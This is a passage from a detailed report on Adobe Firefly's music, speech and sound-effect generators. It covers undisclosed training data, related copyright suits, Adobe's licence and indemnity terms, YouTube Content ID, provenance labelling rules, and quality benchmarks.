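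### What Adobe has not disclosed

Adobe has not said how many hours of audio it used, when it collected the audio or who sold it. The developers of JenBridge, a research system, did report how many hours of licensed songs they used.

Adobe discloses more about its video model, Firefly Video Model 2, which it placed on the EU market on 20 August 2026, the day the audio tools became generally available. The model's training summary lists more than a billion images and between 10,000 and 1 million hours of video. It also mentions newly commissioned footage from creators and production teams. However, the upper figure for video is 100 times the lower one, and the summary does not name the private suppliers. It is also hard to follow in places. For example, Adobe answers "No" when asked if it used publicly available datasets, but elsewhere lists publicly available images under Creative Commons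 licences.

In July 2026, the AI Accountability Lab at Trinity College Dublin gave the similar summary for Image Model 5 a C+ for transparency. The summary scored 72% overall but only 17% for the part on private data sources. A summary for the audio models might therefore still leave out the suppliers. Adobe may not have to publish one, because the EU rule covers general-purpose models, and a model that makes only instrumental music may not count as one.

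#### Payment to musicians

Adobe pays some of the people whose work it trains on, but its published scheme does not mention musicians. Adobe (2026) says that contributors to Adobe Stock received a Firefly bonus on 17 September 2026, the fourth year of such payments. The amount depended on how much of their work Adobe had considered for training over the previous twelve months and how many licences had been sold for that work. The bonus covered photos, videos, vectors, illustrations and AI-generated content. Contributors cannot opt out of training, and the bonus is at Adobe's discretion.

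Costin's word "purchased" suggests that Adobe paid for music up front. The seller may have been a library or a label rather than the musicians, whose contracts would then determine whether they got a share.

#### Consent of the speakers

Firefly Speech could use the voices of two groups of people, those in the training recordings and those whose voices users can pick from the menu. The groups may overlap, and some menu voices may be blends rather than any one person's voice. Adobe does not say who the speakers are, what they agreed to or what they earned.

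The owner of a voice recording is often the company that hired the speaker, so buying the recording does not show that the speaker agreed to have their voice synthesized. An actor may have agreed only to narrate a training course, for example.

In *Lehrman v. Lovo*, two voice actors said they had sold recordings for limited purposes and later found an AI company selling imitations of their voices under other names. On 10 July 2025, Judge Paul Oetken of the federal court in Manhattan dismissed their trademark claims and much of their copyright case, but let them pursue claims for breach of contract and under New York laws that protect a person's voice. A company could therefore license the copyright in a recording and still face a claim from the speaker. There is no public sign of such a dispute over Firefly's voices.

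### Why copying and resemblance are separate questions

Training a model on a song means copying it, which copyright restricts. A developer without permission needs an exception. In the United States this is usually fair use, which courts decide case by case.

Two judges in the Northern District of California took different views of fair use in AI training in the same week. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, on 23 June 2025, Judge William Alsup held that training on books was fair use but building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later settled for $1.5 billion. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, on 25 June, Judge Vince Chhabria ruled for Meta because the authors had presented too little evidence of harm to the market for their books. He added that authors with better evidence would often win.

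Later rulings in the same court have kept the question open. In April 2026, Judge Charles Breyer let authors proceed with a copyright lawsuit against the software company Databricks, according to Bloomberg Law's *Databricks Fails to Shake Authors’ AI Training Copyright Lawsuit* (2026). On 5 May, Judge Jon Tigar did the same in a case against the chipmaker Nvidia, according to Bloomberg Law's *Nvidia Fails to Escape Authors’ AI Class Action Copyright Claims* (2026). Both judges decided only that the allegations were strong enough for the cases to continue.

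A developer could win on training and still lose because its model's output resembles a protected work too closely. According to Sookman, the federal court in Manhattan held in *Ziff Davis v OpenAI* on 15 December 2025 that claims over infringing output could go ahead against OpenAI.

German courts may draw the line less sharply. On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court ruled against OpenAI in a case brought by GEMA, which collects royalties for composers and songwriters. The court held that a model contains copies of song lyrics if it has memorised them and can repeat them.

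A valid training licence covers the copying of music to train a model, but it gives less complete protection against claims that the model's output is too similar to existing music. If Generate Music produced a tune much like a hit song, Adobe would have a good defence under US law if it could show that the model had not been trained on the song, because coincidental similarity is not infringement. But the training data might contain an unauthorised cover version. The model might also reproduce one of its licensed tracks, whose owner may have sold the right to train on it but not the right to publish near-copies.

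Adobe says it also applies safeguards during generation and to the finished output. It has not explained how they work for sound, and a tune is harder to screen than a logo. The Next Web wrote of the August launch that Adobe's promise would be worth no more than anyone else's if a court found that a model trained on licensed data can still produce derivative work.

### AI-generated pictures in Firefly's training data

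Adobe's account of its training data needs an important qualification. In April 2024, Bloomberg reported that about 5% of the images used to train Firefly's first commercial image model were AI-generated, including some from the rival image generator Midjourney. Contributors had submitted the AI-generated images to Adobe Stock, which accepts AI art.

This mattered because artists were already suing Midjourney for training on their work without permission. Adobe could train on Midjourney's images and still truthfully say that it had not scraped the web itself, even though Midjourney had.

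Adobe replied that AI images were a very small part of the submissions, and that it moderated every Stock image to keep out trademarks, recognisable characters and references to artists' names. That kind of check cannot reveal whether the generator that made an image was trained on pirated paintings.

AI-generated material is still part of the training process. The bonus that Adobe paid in September 2026 covers "generative AI content" considered for training, and the summaries for both the image and video models list synthetic data. Both list Firefly Image Model 5 and internal Adobe models as sources, and the video summary adds outside vendors' models. The synthetic data section of the EU's form covers only data that the developer made or commissioned, so AI images that contributors uploaded to Adobe Stock could be in the training data without appearing in that section.

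There is no public evidence that Adobe trained its audio models on AI-generated sound, but it could have. Suno and Udio users had been producing songs in bulk for more than a year before Adobe released its soundtrack beta, and some of those songs may have reached music libraries. Costin's statement that Adobe bought from rights owners does not rule this out, because a library can also sell AI tracks.

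### Lawsuits over Adobe's training data

Since December 2025, authors and shareholders have filed at least five suits over Adobe's AI training.

| Filed | Who sued | Main complaint |
|---|---|---|
| 16 December 2025 | Elizabeth Lyon, author | Adobe trained a language model on pirated books |
| 9 February 2026 | Arthur Kleiner, author | The same |
| 24 April 2026 | SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust, shareholder | Executives adopted an unlawful data strategy |
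| 18 May 2026 | E. Molly Tanzer, author | A further proposed class action over AI training |
| 16 June 2026 | Other shareholders | Executives concealed the use of copyrighted material |

The authors suing Adobe mainly target SlimLM, a set of small language models that Adobe researchers designed to help with documents on phones. Kleiner claims that Adobe wilfully infringed the copyright in hundreds of thousands of books (Bloomberg Law, *Adobe Hit With Copyright Suit Over Training AI on Pirated Books*, 2026). Lyon and Kleiner have since filed a joint complaint (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Consolidated copyright complaint v. Adobe in Lyon lawsuit filed*, 2026), and Adobe has filed its answer (ChatGPT Is Eating the World, *Lyon v. Adobe*). *Tanzer v. Adobe Inc* (2026) is before the same federal court, the Northern District of California.

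SEIU Pension Plan Master Trust's *Verified Stockholder Derivative Complaint* (2026) alleges that Adobe trained SlimLM on SlimPajama, a cleaned-up copy of the RedPajama dataset, which included a collection of pirated books called Books3. The complaint is not reliable on every detail, since it attributes Anthropic's $1.5 billion settlement to a case brought by music publishers, when the money went to the authors in *Bartz*.

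None of this directly concerns the audio tools, since SlimPajama is text and a model could not have learned from it how anything sounds. The plaintiffs in the June suit try to make the connection by arguing that Adobe misled investors when it called Firefly "commercially safe", according to Tech Jacks Solutions' *Adobe Shareholder Suit Targets Firefly's "Commercially Safe" AI Claims as Securities Fraud* (2026). Price's *Adobe Faces Derivative Claims For AI Copyright Infringement* (2026) describes the claim more broadly, as concealment about the company's AI tools. Evidence about SlimLM would not show that Adobe lacked licences for Firefly's music, speech or sound effects.

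The text encoder, which processes the prompt, could have been trained on scraped text, since developers often use a ready-made encoder trained on text from the web. Adobe has not said which encoder its audio models use, or whether "trained only on licensed and public domain data" includes it. Training the encoder on scraped text would be unlikely to make a generated track infringe anyone's song, but it would make the word "only" inaccurate.

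The suits are more useful as a warning about suppliers. Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026), a legal guide, describes *Lyon* as part of a shift towards disputes over data lineage, meaning where each dataset came from and who handled it. If the allegations are right, Adobe used a dataset two steps removed from the pirated books. Its audio suppliers could have made similar mistakes, and outsiders can't check without knowing the suppliers' names.

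### What Suno and Udio did

Suno and Udio, two popular AI song generators, trained without licences. On 24 June 2024 the three major record companies, Universal, Sony and Warner, sued both, Suno in federal court in Massachusetts and Udio in Manhattan. That August, Suno admitted that its training data included essentially all music files of reasonable quality on the open internet, or tens of millions of recordings, but argued that this was fair use. In September 2025 the record companies added a claim that Suno had taken songs from YouTube by getting around its copy protection. How a company obtained its training files is also the issue that cost Anthropic so much money.

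Some of the record companies then exchanged their lawsuits for licences:

- **29 October 2025:** Universal settled with Udio and agreed to license music for a new service. Udio stopped users from downloading their songs.
- **19 November 2025:** Warner settled with Udio and also granted a licence.
- **25 November 2025:** Warner settled with Suno, which promised to replace its existing models with licensed ones in 2026 and to restrict downloads.

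The deals did not cover Sony's claims against either company or Universal's claims against Suno. In August 2026 Suno moved to watermark and fingerprint its output and to cap downloads, according to The Next Web.

Someone making a video needs music they can use outside the service that generated it, which a licence between a record company and an AI developer does not guarantee. A Udio song that cannot be exported from Udio is no use as a soundtrack, even if the training data was licensed. Adobe's main advantage over song generators that have since turned to licensing may be that it bought, or says it bought, rights that let customers use the music elsewhere.

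Suno also lost in Germany, where a court ruled in July 2026 that it had broken copyright law, according to The Next Web. GEMA had sued it at the Munich Regional Court in January 2025, complaining that it produced songs confusingly similar to hits such as "Forever Young" and "Mambo No. 5". A model with no pop hits in its training data would be much less likely to produce the kind of songs GEMA complained about.

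Jason Isbell, a Grammy-winning songwriter, and several other musicians filed a proposed class action in Massachusetts accusing Suno of exploiting their identifying attributes, according to Law360's *Jason Isbell Says Suno Exploits Identities Like 'The Borg'*. Like the voice actors in the Lovo case, they object to the use of something more personal than a recording. Generate Music makes only instrumentals, so it is less exposed to complaints about imitating singers, though instrumentalists can have recognisable styles too.

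### Licensed rivals that disclose more

Other companies also offer music generators trained on licensed data, and some say more than Adobe about where that data came from. When ElevenLabs launched its music generator in 2025, it named two licensors, Kobalt and Merlin, Music Business Worldwide reported. Kobalt is a music publisher, which handles rights in songs, and Merlin negotiates for independent record labels, which own recordings, so together they cover both copyrights in a piece of music. The ElevenLabs models in Firefly's Generate Speech make speech, so these music licences have no bearing on whose voices those models use.

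Evans and colleagues at Stability AI describe the make-up of Stable Audio 3's training data in enough detail to suggest why the model has particular faults, such as long tracks drifting towards ambient and classical music. Adobe's customers have no comparable information to help them work out why Firefly handles one genre better than another.

The most open example is an older model, Stable Audio Open. Its 2024 paper lists 486,492 training recordings, of which 472,618 came from the sound-sharing site Freesound and 13,874 from the Free Music Archive, all under Creative Commons licences. Because anyone can upload a famous song and label it free to use, the researchers picked out the Freesound recordings that seemed to contain music and had a content-identification company check them for copyrighted songs. Adobe has not described any such check on the audio it buys, though it may do something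 similar.

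## What users may do with the audio

Customers cannot inspect the data used to train Firefly's audio tools, so they rely on Adobe's promises about the audio the tools generate. Adobe makes these promises in an announcement, product pages, a FAQ and several contracts, and it promises less in the contracts than in its marketing.

Adobe calls the music "universally licensed", but the phrase does not appear in its generative AI terms. Adobe comes closest to defining it on the product page for Generate Music, where it describes the tracks as royalty-free and usable in anything "from personal social content to national advertising campaigns". Royalty-free means the user owes Adobe nothing extra when more people hear the music.

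### What Adobe's terms allow

Customers can use Firefly's output in commercial projects, according to the Firefly FAQ (Adobe, 2026), which was updated on 10 November. This includes output from beta features unless Adobe states otherwise in the product. The FAQ does not distinguish between free and paid accounts.

Adobe's generative AI terms, which took effect on 23 April 2026, classify everything a user generates as that user's "Content" (Adobe, 2026). Under the General Terms, users keep all rights to their Content and Adobe claims no ownership of it (Adobe, 2025).

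A freelancer who generates a track for a bakery's television advert can edit the track, charge for it and hand it over, and the bakery can broadcast it without paying Adobe again. Broadcasters usually want a cue sheet naming the composer of each piece of music, which is a problem because a Firefly track has no composer.

The definition also exempts generated tracks from Adobe's ban on distributing files separately. In November 2025, Malaka_Shashiranga5641 (2025), who had heard of such a ban, asked in *Firefly Generate Soundtrack (Free Credits)* whether they could upload a long track to YouTube with only a still image. The ban in the General Terms covers "Content Files", the assets that Adobe supplies with its software, and Adobe specifies in the generative AI terms that output is not a Content File.

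The Adobe employee who answered reached the same conclusion without explaining it, telling the user they could use the sound "any way you like". In *Using Adobe Firefly AI sound effects in your own music*, an Adobe community manager gave a similar answer in March 2026 to elias86, who wanted to publish music containing Firefly effects on Spotify. But streaming services have their own rules. YouTube, for example, does not share advertising revenue on videos it considers mass-produced or repetitive, which could include an hour of looped music over a still image.

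"Any way you like" was also too generous, because Adobe sets several limits:

- Nobody may use the output to train or improve an AI model.
- Users must not write prompts meant to copy a protected work, or upload material they have no right to use.
- Users must not impersonate other people, according to the user guidelines that Adobe (2026) updated on 15 May. This matters most for synthetic speech.
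- Users must not make commercial use of anything produced with a version that Adobe labels "trial", "evaluation" or "not for resale". The ordinary free account does not appear to be one of these.

A user who submits output to the public Firefly gallery gives Adobe a permanent licence to use it in marketing and to let other customers generate from it, so a track for a client's campaign is better kept out of the gallery.

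Adobe's contract differs most from its marketing on who bears the legal risk. In the April terms, Adobe gives no warranty that the output will not violate someone else's rights, and makes users solely responsible for how they use it. Under the General Terms, users must also cover Adobe's costs from claims that arise from their Content. An individual subscriber sued over a "commercially safe" track could therefore, in principle, have to pay for Adobe's defence as well as their own, although consumer law in some countries may limit this.

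### Who has the indemnity

Under an indemnity, Adobe instead promises to defend the customer and pay the damages if a third party sues over the output. Most Firefly users do not have an indemnity, and Adobe's announcement of the August launch does not mention one, although The Next Web wrote of the launch that "The claim that matters is the indemnity, not the audio".

Under the April terms, it applies only to Creative Cloud for teams and Creative Cloud for enterprise customers who have bought a Creative Cloud Pro Plus or Creative Cloud Edition 4 plan that includes it. Adobe says large organisations can also buy it with a site licence for Adobe Express and Firefly. Adobe also sells a similarly named plan, Firefly Pro Plus for teams, which it advertises as including "commercially safe AI", but that plan is not named as eligible in the April terms.

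Having the right plan is not enough, because the indemnity covers only the features on a list. The version in Adobe's *Eligible Firefly Features* (2025), dated 30 September 2025, gives the following picture:

| Output | Position on the list |
|---|---|
| Sound effects from text or voice | Covered from 30 September 2025 |
| Music | Not listed |
| Speech from the Firefly model | Not listed |
| Speech from an ElevenLabs model | Excluded, because Adobe did not train the model |

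Adobe's September 2025 list of indemnified features excludes betas, so it could not have included the music and speech tools, which Adobe released as betas four weeks later. Adobe reserves the right to add features and may have done so after August 2026. The list already covered Firefly's translated speech and talking avatars, so Adobe does not object in general to indemnifying synthetic voices. A business that wants protection for a soundtrack or voiceover can check by asking for the current list and looking for the tool by name.

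The exclusion of betas also suggests that Generate Sound Effects had left beta by 30 September 2025. Its help pages alone show it out of beta only from about two months later.

Finally, someone with a qualifying plan has to download or export the output. Placing a sound in a project is not enough. If an agency has the plan but its freelancer does not, the agency should export the audio.

### What can void it

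Adobe will not pay for a claim that arises from a change to the output, from combining it with other material, or from the context in which the customer uses it. These exclusions matter a great deal for audio because editors usually trim generated background music, lower it under a voice and combine it with pictures.

Trimming a track probably does not by itself cancel the indemnity. Adobe's *PSLT* (2024), its contract for larger customers, excludes claims only "to the extent" that they arise from the change or combination. If a composer complained that a generated melody copied theirs, the complaint would arise from the melody, whatever pictures went with it. But Adobe could argue that the exclusion covers a remix, or an effect that became recognisable only after an editor slowed it down. Keeping the untouched WAV file would help show where the problem came from.

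Adobe also will not cover a sound effect if the user guided it with a recording that would itself infringe someone's rights, such as a clip from a film. To be covered, the customer must report a claim promptly, let Adobe control the defence and stop using the output when Adobe tells them to.

Even a user with a valid claim may recover little money from Adobe. The April terms cap Adobe's liability at US$10,000 per output or per claim. In the United States, a court can award up to $150,000 for each work that someone wilfully infringed, and legal fees may exceed that. The contract for larger customers sets no cap of its own, so the limit depends on the customer's main agreement with Adobe.

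When an agency is the customer, the indemnity covers use by the agency and its affiliates, which are companies under common control. The bakery in the earlier example is neither, so the indemnity would probably not help if a songwriter sued the bakery for broadcasting the advert.

### Speech from the ElevenLabs model

A voiceover made with an ElevenLabs model is still the user's Content under Adobe's terms, but Adobe offers much less reassurance about it. Adobe treats the model as a third-party service, offered "solely as a convenience". Users deal with the third party over that service and must comply with any terms it sets. They must also be at least 18.

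Adobe's newer indemnity for partner models does not cover audio. The community manager who answered elias86 warned that some third-party models may have more restrictive licensing or unclear copyright status. For a voiceover in a national campaign, the Firefly model is legally simpler, if one of its voices is good enough.

### Why owning a track may not stop others copying it

A user can have permission to use a track without having the right to stop others from using it. Under Adobe's enterprise terms, the customer "owns Output" (Adobe, 2026), but this applies only between Adobe and the customer. Adobe cannot create a copyright by contract, and it warns in the same terms that intellectual property law may not protect the output.

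In the United States, copyright requires a human author. The computer scientist Stephen Thaler tried to register a picture with his AI system as its only author. The federal appeals court in Washington ruled against him in *Thaler v. Perlmutter* in March 2025, and the Supreme Court declined to hear the case in March 2026. Because Thaler had disclaimed any human authorship, the ruling did not settle how much a person must contribute to a work made with AI for it to qualify for copyright.

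The US Copyright Office concluded in January 2025, in the second part of its *Copyright and Artificial Intelligence* report, that prompts alone do not give users enough control over current systems to make them authors, however much time they spend revising the prompts. People can still have copyright in their own material that remains perceptible in the output, and in their creative selection, arrangement or modification of the output. The artist Jason Allen, who says he wrote more than 600 prompts for one picture, has challenged the Office's approach in a federal court in Colorado.

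The three Firefly tools come out differently under these rules:

- **Music.** Choosing tags for mood and style is probably far too little for copyright in the track. Someone could copy the bakery's music into their own advert, and the bakery would have no copyright claim over it.
- **Speech.** The synthetic reading probably has no copyright, but a script that a person wrote does. Anyone who copied the whole voiceover would also copy the script, so a voiceover has better protection than music.
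- **Sound effects.** A user who roars into a microphone contributes a performance. The finished roar follows its timing and loudness, but it is uncertain whether a court would find enough of the performance in the result.

A video that combines Firefly-generated sounds can have its own copyright as a human arrangement. That copyright would help against someone who reposted the video, but not against someone who took only the music. A freelancer who promises a client exclusive copyright in the soundtrack may therefore be promising a right that does not exist. The freelancer can promise not to reuse the track, but Adobe warns that other users may generate the same or similar output.

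The United Kingdom's copyright act of 1988 protects computer-generated music with no human author for 50 years, and treats whoever made "the arrangements necessary" for its creation as the author. It also protects sound recordings separately, without requiring them to be original. A British user might therefore have rights in a track that an American user would not. Courts have not settled who makes these arrangements, the person who writes the prompt or the company that runs the model, though Adobe's disclaimer of ownership favours the user. The government has consulted on abolishing the protection for computer-generated works. Adobe's FAQ refers customers with copyright questions to a local lawyer.

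### Whether Firefly music can trigger a copyright claim

Adobe's product page extends its promise about takedowns to "no worries about content getting flagged". The main test of that promise is Content ID, YouTube's system for finding copyrighted material in uploads.

Rights holders give YouTube reference copies of their recordings, and its system turns each one into a fingerprint. A fingerprint is a code computed from the audio waveform that can still match after some alteration (PetaPixel, *Why Photographers Should Care About the New Content Authenticity App*, 2025). The system then compares every new upload with the stored fingerprints.

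YouTube does not publish its exact method, but Avery Wang's 2003 description of the music-recognition service Shazam shows how such matching can work:

1. The software finds the strongest frequencies at each moment of a recording.
2. It stores pairs of these peaks with the time between them. A peak at 440 Hz followed half a second later by one at 660 Hz becomes (440, 660, 0.5).
3. It looks for the same pairs in the reference recordings.
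4. It checks whether the matches line up. If pairs at 12, 14 and 17 seconds in the upload match pairs at 2, 4 and 7 seconds in a reference, the gap is always 10 seconds, which suggests that the upload contains the same recording.

YouTube's Content ID identifies similar sound but does not check licences, so it does not detect whether Adobe has permitted the use. A lawful track can therefore still match someone's reference file.

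For Firefly music, the most likely cause of a copyright claim on YouTube is probably another person using the same track. Someone could copy it from the bakery's advert, release it as their own song and register it through a music distributor. Two users could also generate nearly identical tracks, but Adobe calls this unlikely because both would need the same prompt and the same random starting number out of billions. YouTube requires exclusive rights in reference recordings and doesn't accept sound effects or production loops as references. These rules should exclude most Firefly audio, but YouTube relies on rights holders and distributors to follow them.

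False matches happen even with sounds nobody could sensibly own. In 2018 the Australian musician Sebastian Tomczak reported five copyright claims against a ten-hour video of white noise he had generated himself. YouTube's first published figures show more than 722 million Content ID claims in the first half of 2021. Uploaders disputed fewer than 1% of them and won about 60% of those disputes. These figures don't show the overall error rate, because many people with a good case never file a dispute.

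A claimant can block the video, collect its advertising revenue or just track its audience. If the uploader disputes the claim, the claimant has 30 days to respond, so a short advertising campaign may be over before the uploader wins the dispute.

No well-documented public case of a YouTube Content ID claim against a Firefly track appears to exist. That is mildly encouraging, but the music tool has existed only since October 2025, and most creators settle such claims privately. When a user named Malaka_Shashiranga5641 asked Adobe whether a track would avoid Content ID claims, an Adobe employee replied about commercial use but did not answer the question. Adobe's licence gives users a good reason to dispute a false claim, but it cannot prevent one. Saving the original file, the prompt and the date would make the dispute easier.

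### How Adobe marks the audio as AI-made

Content Credentials are signed metadata that records how a file was made. They use a standard called C2PA, named after the coalition that maintains it. Adobe attaches them to music from Firefly, and in August 2026 it began extending automatic marking across its software, including to audio and supported third-party models. Users cannot turn off this marking, according to Adobe's *Generative AI content transparency*. The metadata can include the AI system and model, the time of creation, a unique identifier, and whether the AI generated or edited the content.

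Listeners can't hear the credentials. To read them, a person has to upload the file to Adobe's Inspect page or use other software that can display them. Someone who wants to copy a track can also learn from the credentials that it may have no copyright in the United States.

If an editor uses a Firefly track in Premiere and exports the project as a WAV, MP3, MP4 or MOV file, the new file includes Adobe's Content Credentials metadata. Editing software that does not support the credentials may remove them, and websites that convert uploaded files may do the same. Adobe does not control what outside services do with the information.

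Users who lose Content Credentials by accident are probably not in breach of contract. Adobe tells users not to remove the credentials, but in November 2023 a community manager told a customer in *Question about Content Credentials in Adobe Firefly* that customers could use editing tools that do not preserve them. The restriction was aimed at people who deliberately strip the credentials, for example to mislead others. The 2026 enterprise terms support that interpretation, since they forbid customers to remove the credentials "intentionally".

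A watermark would last longer than metadata because it hides a small signal in the sound itself. PetaPixel notes that a good watermark can survive added noise and even re-recording, which removes metadata completely. A fingerprint could also link a file that has lost its metadata to credentials in a database. Adobe's *Content Credentials for enterprise content* mentions invisible watermarking and fingerprinting, but it is unclear whether Adobe uses either for Firefly's music, speech and sound effects.

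### Which labels the law and the platforms require

Adobe attributes the August rollout to new transparency laws. Article 50 of the EU's AI Act now requires providers to make synthetic content machine-readable as such, and the European Commission's guidance lists C2PA as one method, according to The Next Web's *Adobe for Slack turns chat threads into Firefly images, video and PDFs*. California's AI Transparency Act, in force since August 2026, also requires large providers to embed a hidden disclosure in generated images, video and audio. From January 2027, California will require large platforms to show users the origin information they find in files and forbid them from knowingly removing it.

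Adobe's automatic metadata addresses the company's own duty as a provider. Users can have a separate duty under Article 50 to tell their audience about deepfakes, meaning content that resembles real people, places or events and could pass as genuine. A synthetic voice that sounds like a particular politician could qualify, as could a generated gunshot in footage presented as news, but background music for a bakery rarely would. The duty is lighter for obviously artistic or fictional work and does not apply to personal, non-professional use.

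Platforms can require disclosure beyond the metadata Adobe adds to the file. TikTok requires creators to label realistic AI-generated audio, images and video. YouTube asks creators to disclose realistic synthetic content when they upload, and its guidance has listed synthetically generated music as an example. A Firefly user who adds an AI soundtrack to an otherwise ordinary video may therefore need to tick YouTube's disclosure box.

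## How good the audio is

Adobe describes the sound from all three tools as "studio-quality". The term has no agreed technical meaning, and Adobe did not define it at the August 2026 launch. It could mean the file format, the absence of audible faults such as hiss or slurred words, or fitness for publication. Adobe explicitly claimed that the audio is fit for publication, calling it "built for real production" and "ready for finished work".

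### What Adobe documents

Adobe documents little about the format of the audio files. Like the music, sound effects download as WAV files, or as MP4 if the user wants the video too, according to Adobe's *Create unique soundscapes with the free AI sound effect generator*. Adobe's instructions for Firefly Speech do not name a format, though the example in its developer guide, *Using the Text-to-speech API*, requests WAV. Adobe does not give the sample rate or bit depth for any of the three tools, or say whether the sound is stereo or mono.

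A WAV file usually holds uncompressed audio, so saving in that format does no further damage, but the recording itself can still be muffled or mono. A buyer would learn more from the missing sample rate and bit depth. The highest frequency a file can hold is half its sample rate, so 44.1 kHz is enough for everything people can hear. Bit depth sets the range between the loudest possible sound and the format's own background noise, at about 6 decibels per bit. CDs use 44.1 kHz and 16 bits, which gives a range of about 96 decibels. ElevenLabs lists the same sample rate and bit depth for WAV speech from its own site in *What audio formats do you support?*, but its voices may come out differently through Firefly.

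Customers can find these figures for a Firefly file by opening it in an audio editor, but the format only sets an upper limit on quality. If a model produced nothing above 8 kHz, saving the result at 48 kHz would not add the missing treble.

Adobe appears to have published no error rates or listening tests for audible faults in any of the tools' output. It instead describes the Firefly Speech Model's voices as "life-like" and the sound effects as "studio-grade".

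### What TechRadar's reviewer heard

Steve Clark, who covers creative software and hardware for TechRadar, tried all three tools for an article published on launch day. He thought they mostly worked well, although he is not enthusiastic about AI in creative work, which he called "a facsimile of art".

Generate Music did best. It made four tracks for the 27-second tablet clip in a couple of seconds. Clark found them "a bit generic", though usable for a rushed project. He preferred a batch made after he changed several settings at once, but a new batch would have differed anyway, so it is unclear which change helped, if any.

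Clark tested Generate Speech with Shelley's sonnet "Ozymandias". The voice said "lan" for "land" in the first line, and he had to adjust the pauses so the reading didn't sound rushed. He also found the preview awkward. He considered the speech far better than the robotic voices of the past but thought it couldn't match a performer on lines that need nuance. A sonnet is hard to read aloud well, and the tool might have done better with a product tutorial.

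In his first test of the sound effects, Clark described a sound for a 12-second clip and clicked "Enhance Prompt", which changed his prompt to "A sliding whistle descending softly with a metallic timbre and gentle resonance". All four results were "ear-piercing". He then tried "crickets in a field". He didn't rate the crickets separately, but wrote that across a range of generations he couldn't tell the AI sounds from those on an old effects CD he owned. He didn't describe a blind comparison, and an old CD is a fairly modest standard.

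Other first-hand accounts provide less evidence. Engadget's report of a good zipper sound and weaker footsteps was based on an Adobe demonstration. The complaints about slurred voices in April 2026 concerned a short-lived fault, and people are more likely to post when something goes wrong.

A few attempts can reveal a fault but give little evidence of how common it is. If ten prompts all produce good results, the tool could still fail 26% of the time, because at that rate about one in 20 sets of ten prompts would have no failures. By the same reasoning, after 100 good results in a row, the tool could still fail 3% of the time.

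### How the models rank in blind comparisons

In a blind comparison, listeners choose between two clips without knowing which model made them. The ElevenLabs model in Generate Speech has a public score from such a test, but no Firefly audio model appears to have one.

The score comes from Artificial Analysis, a company that benchmarks AI models. Its *Text to Speech Benchmarking Methodology* describes the procedure. Two models generate speech from the same text, using voices of the same gender and accent. Listeners hear the clips at matched loudness and in random order, and must play a minimum portion of each before voting. Most votes come from a paid panel, which for English consists of native speakers living in the United States or the United Kingdom.

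The company converts the votes into Elo scores, a type of rating best known from chess. If models A and B have scores R_A and R_B, the expected share of votes for A is

1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

Equal scores give 50%, and a lead of 100 points gives 64%.

In early August 2026, Artificial Analysis' *Speech Arena Leaderboard* ranked 92 models, none of them from Firefly. ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 was 29th. The last column of this table applies the formula to some of the scores:

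| Model | Rank | Elo score | Expected share of votes against Multilingual v2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simba 3.2 | 1 | 1,229 | 68% |
| Gemini 3.1 Flash TTS | 3 | 1,212 | 66% |
| Eleven v3 | 10 | 1,173 | 61% |
| ElevenLabs Multilingual v2 | 29 | 1,097 | – |
| Polly Standard | 92 | 809 | 16% |

Multilingual v2 dates from August 2023, which is old for a speech model, but listeners would still prefer it to the leading model about a third of the time. Firefly customers who chose it at launch got a respectable voice, though ElevenLabs had already improved on it. The August list did not include Eleven v4, which Adobe had added to Generate Speech by December.

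These votes measure only which clip sounds more natural. Artificial Analysis tests pronunciation separately, using a fixed set of difficult sentences. For most clips, at least three reviewers judge whether the voice said each marked word or phrase correctly. The set includes words with two pronunciations, such as "wound", and abbreviations, file names and technical terms. Such a test would be a good way to measure how often Firefly Speech mispronounces a word like "HAZOP".

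Firefly Speech's absence from Artificial Analysis's tests doesn't show that it would do badly. Artificial Analysis selects models for their popularity and performance, and mostly tests those available through an API, which lets other software call the model. Adobe sells a text-to-speech API, so a test looks feasible, though it is unclear whether the API and Generate Speech use the same model. Firefly Speech could compete only on American voices, because it has no British accent.

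Adobe had no model in the top five of Artificial Analysis' *Instrumental Leaderboard* in May 2026. Two song generators were almost level at the top, Mureka V9 with 1,177 points and Suno V5.5 with 1,171. Older versions of both came next, followed by StepAudio 3 Music. ElevenLabs' Eleven Music v2 was tenth with 1,050.

Suno v6 led Artificial Analysis' later ranking of music with vocals, *AA-Music-Vocal v1.1*, ahead of a smaller version of the model and Mureka V9.5. The instrumental ranking is more relevant to Generate Music, but it compares music on its own, while Adobe markets the tool for making video soundtracks.

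### Whether automatic scores can replace listeners

Recent results suggest that automatic scores would be a poor substitute for listening panels, though they are much cheaper and anyone with enough Firefly tracks could calculate them.

*Academic Text-to-Music Grand Challenge* (Hsieh, Lee and colleagues, 2026) describes a contest in which teams trained instrumental music models from scratch on the same data. The organisers used three automatic scores to choose six finalists. FAD compares a set of clips with real music, CLAP measures how well a clip matches its prompt, and concept coverage uses an audio-capable AI model to check whether each clip has the requested genre, instrument and mood. Thirty-five volunteers then rated ten-second clips from the finalists and from MusicGen-small, which had trained on at least five times as much music.

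| Model | FAD (lower is better) | CLAP score | Concept coverage | Listeners' overall rating, out of 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MusicGen-small | 0.574 | 0.370 | 0.875 | 3.54 |
| Entry p05 | 0.514 | 0.306 | 0.800 | 3.34 |
| Entry e07 | 0.417 | 0.261 | 0.867 | 3.25 |
| Entry e01 | 0.577 | 0.338 | 0.863 | 3.23 |
| Entry e08 | 0.495 | 0.295 | 0.804 | 3.12 |
| Entry e05 | 0.487 | 0.305 | 0.800 | 2.97 |
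| Entry p00 | 0.557 | 0.311 | 0.796 | 2.01 |

The entry listeners liked best had the second-worst FAD of the seven. Listeners rated entry p00 almost a full point below every other finalist, although its three automatic scores were about as good as those of Stable Audio Open, which was not in the listening test. Listeners also preferred p05 to e05, a smaller model from the same team, although p05 had a slightly worse FAD and nearly identical scores otherwise.

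The test used only 25 clips from each model and individual ratings varied widely, so the small differences near the top may be due to chance. The gap below p00's nearest rival is less likely to be.

The organisers also left unusual combinations out of the automatic ranking, because nobody had checked whether the scores work for them. Their example was calm heavy metal, which Adobe also warns its users about. The tags "calm" and "heavy metal" never occurred together in the contest's source collection of 55,701 tracks, which fits the idea that music models handle such prompts badly because they lack examples.

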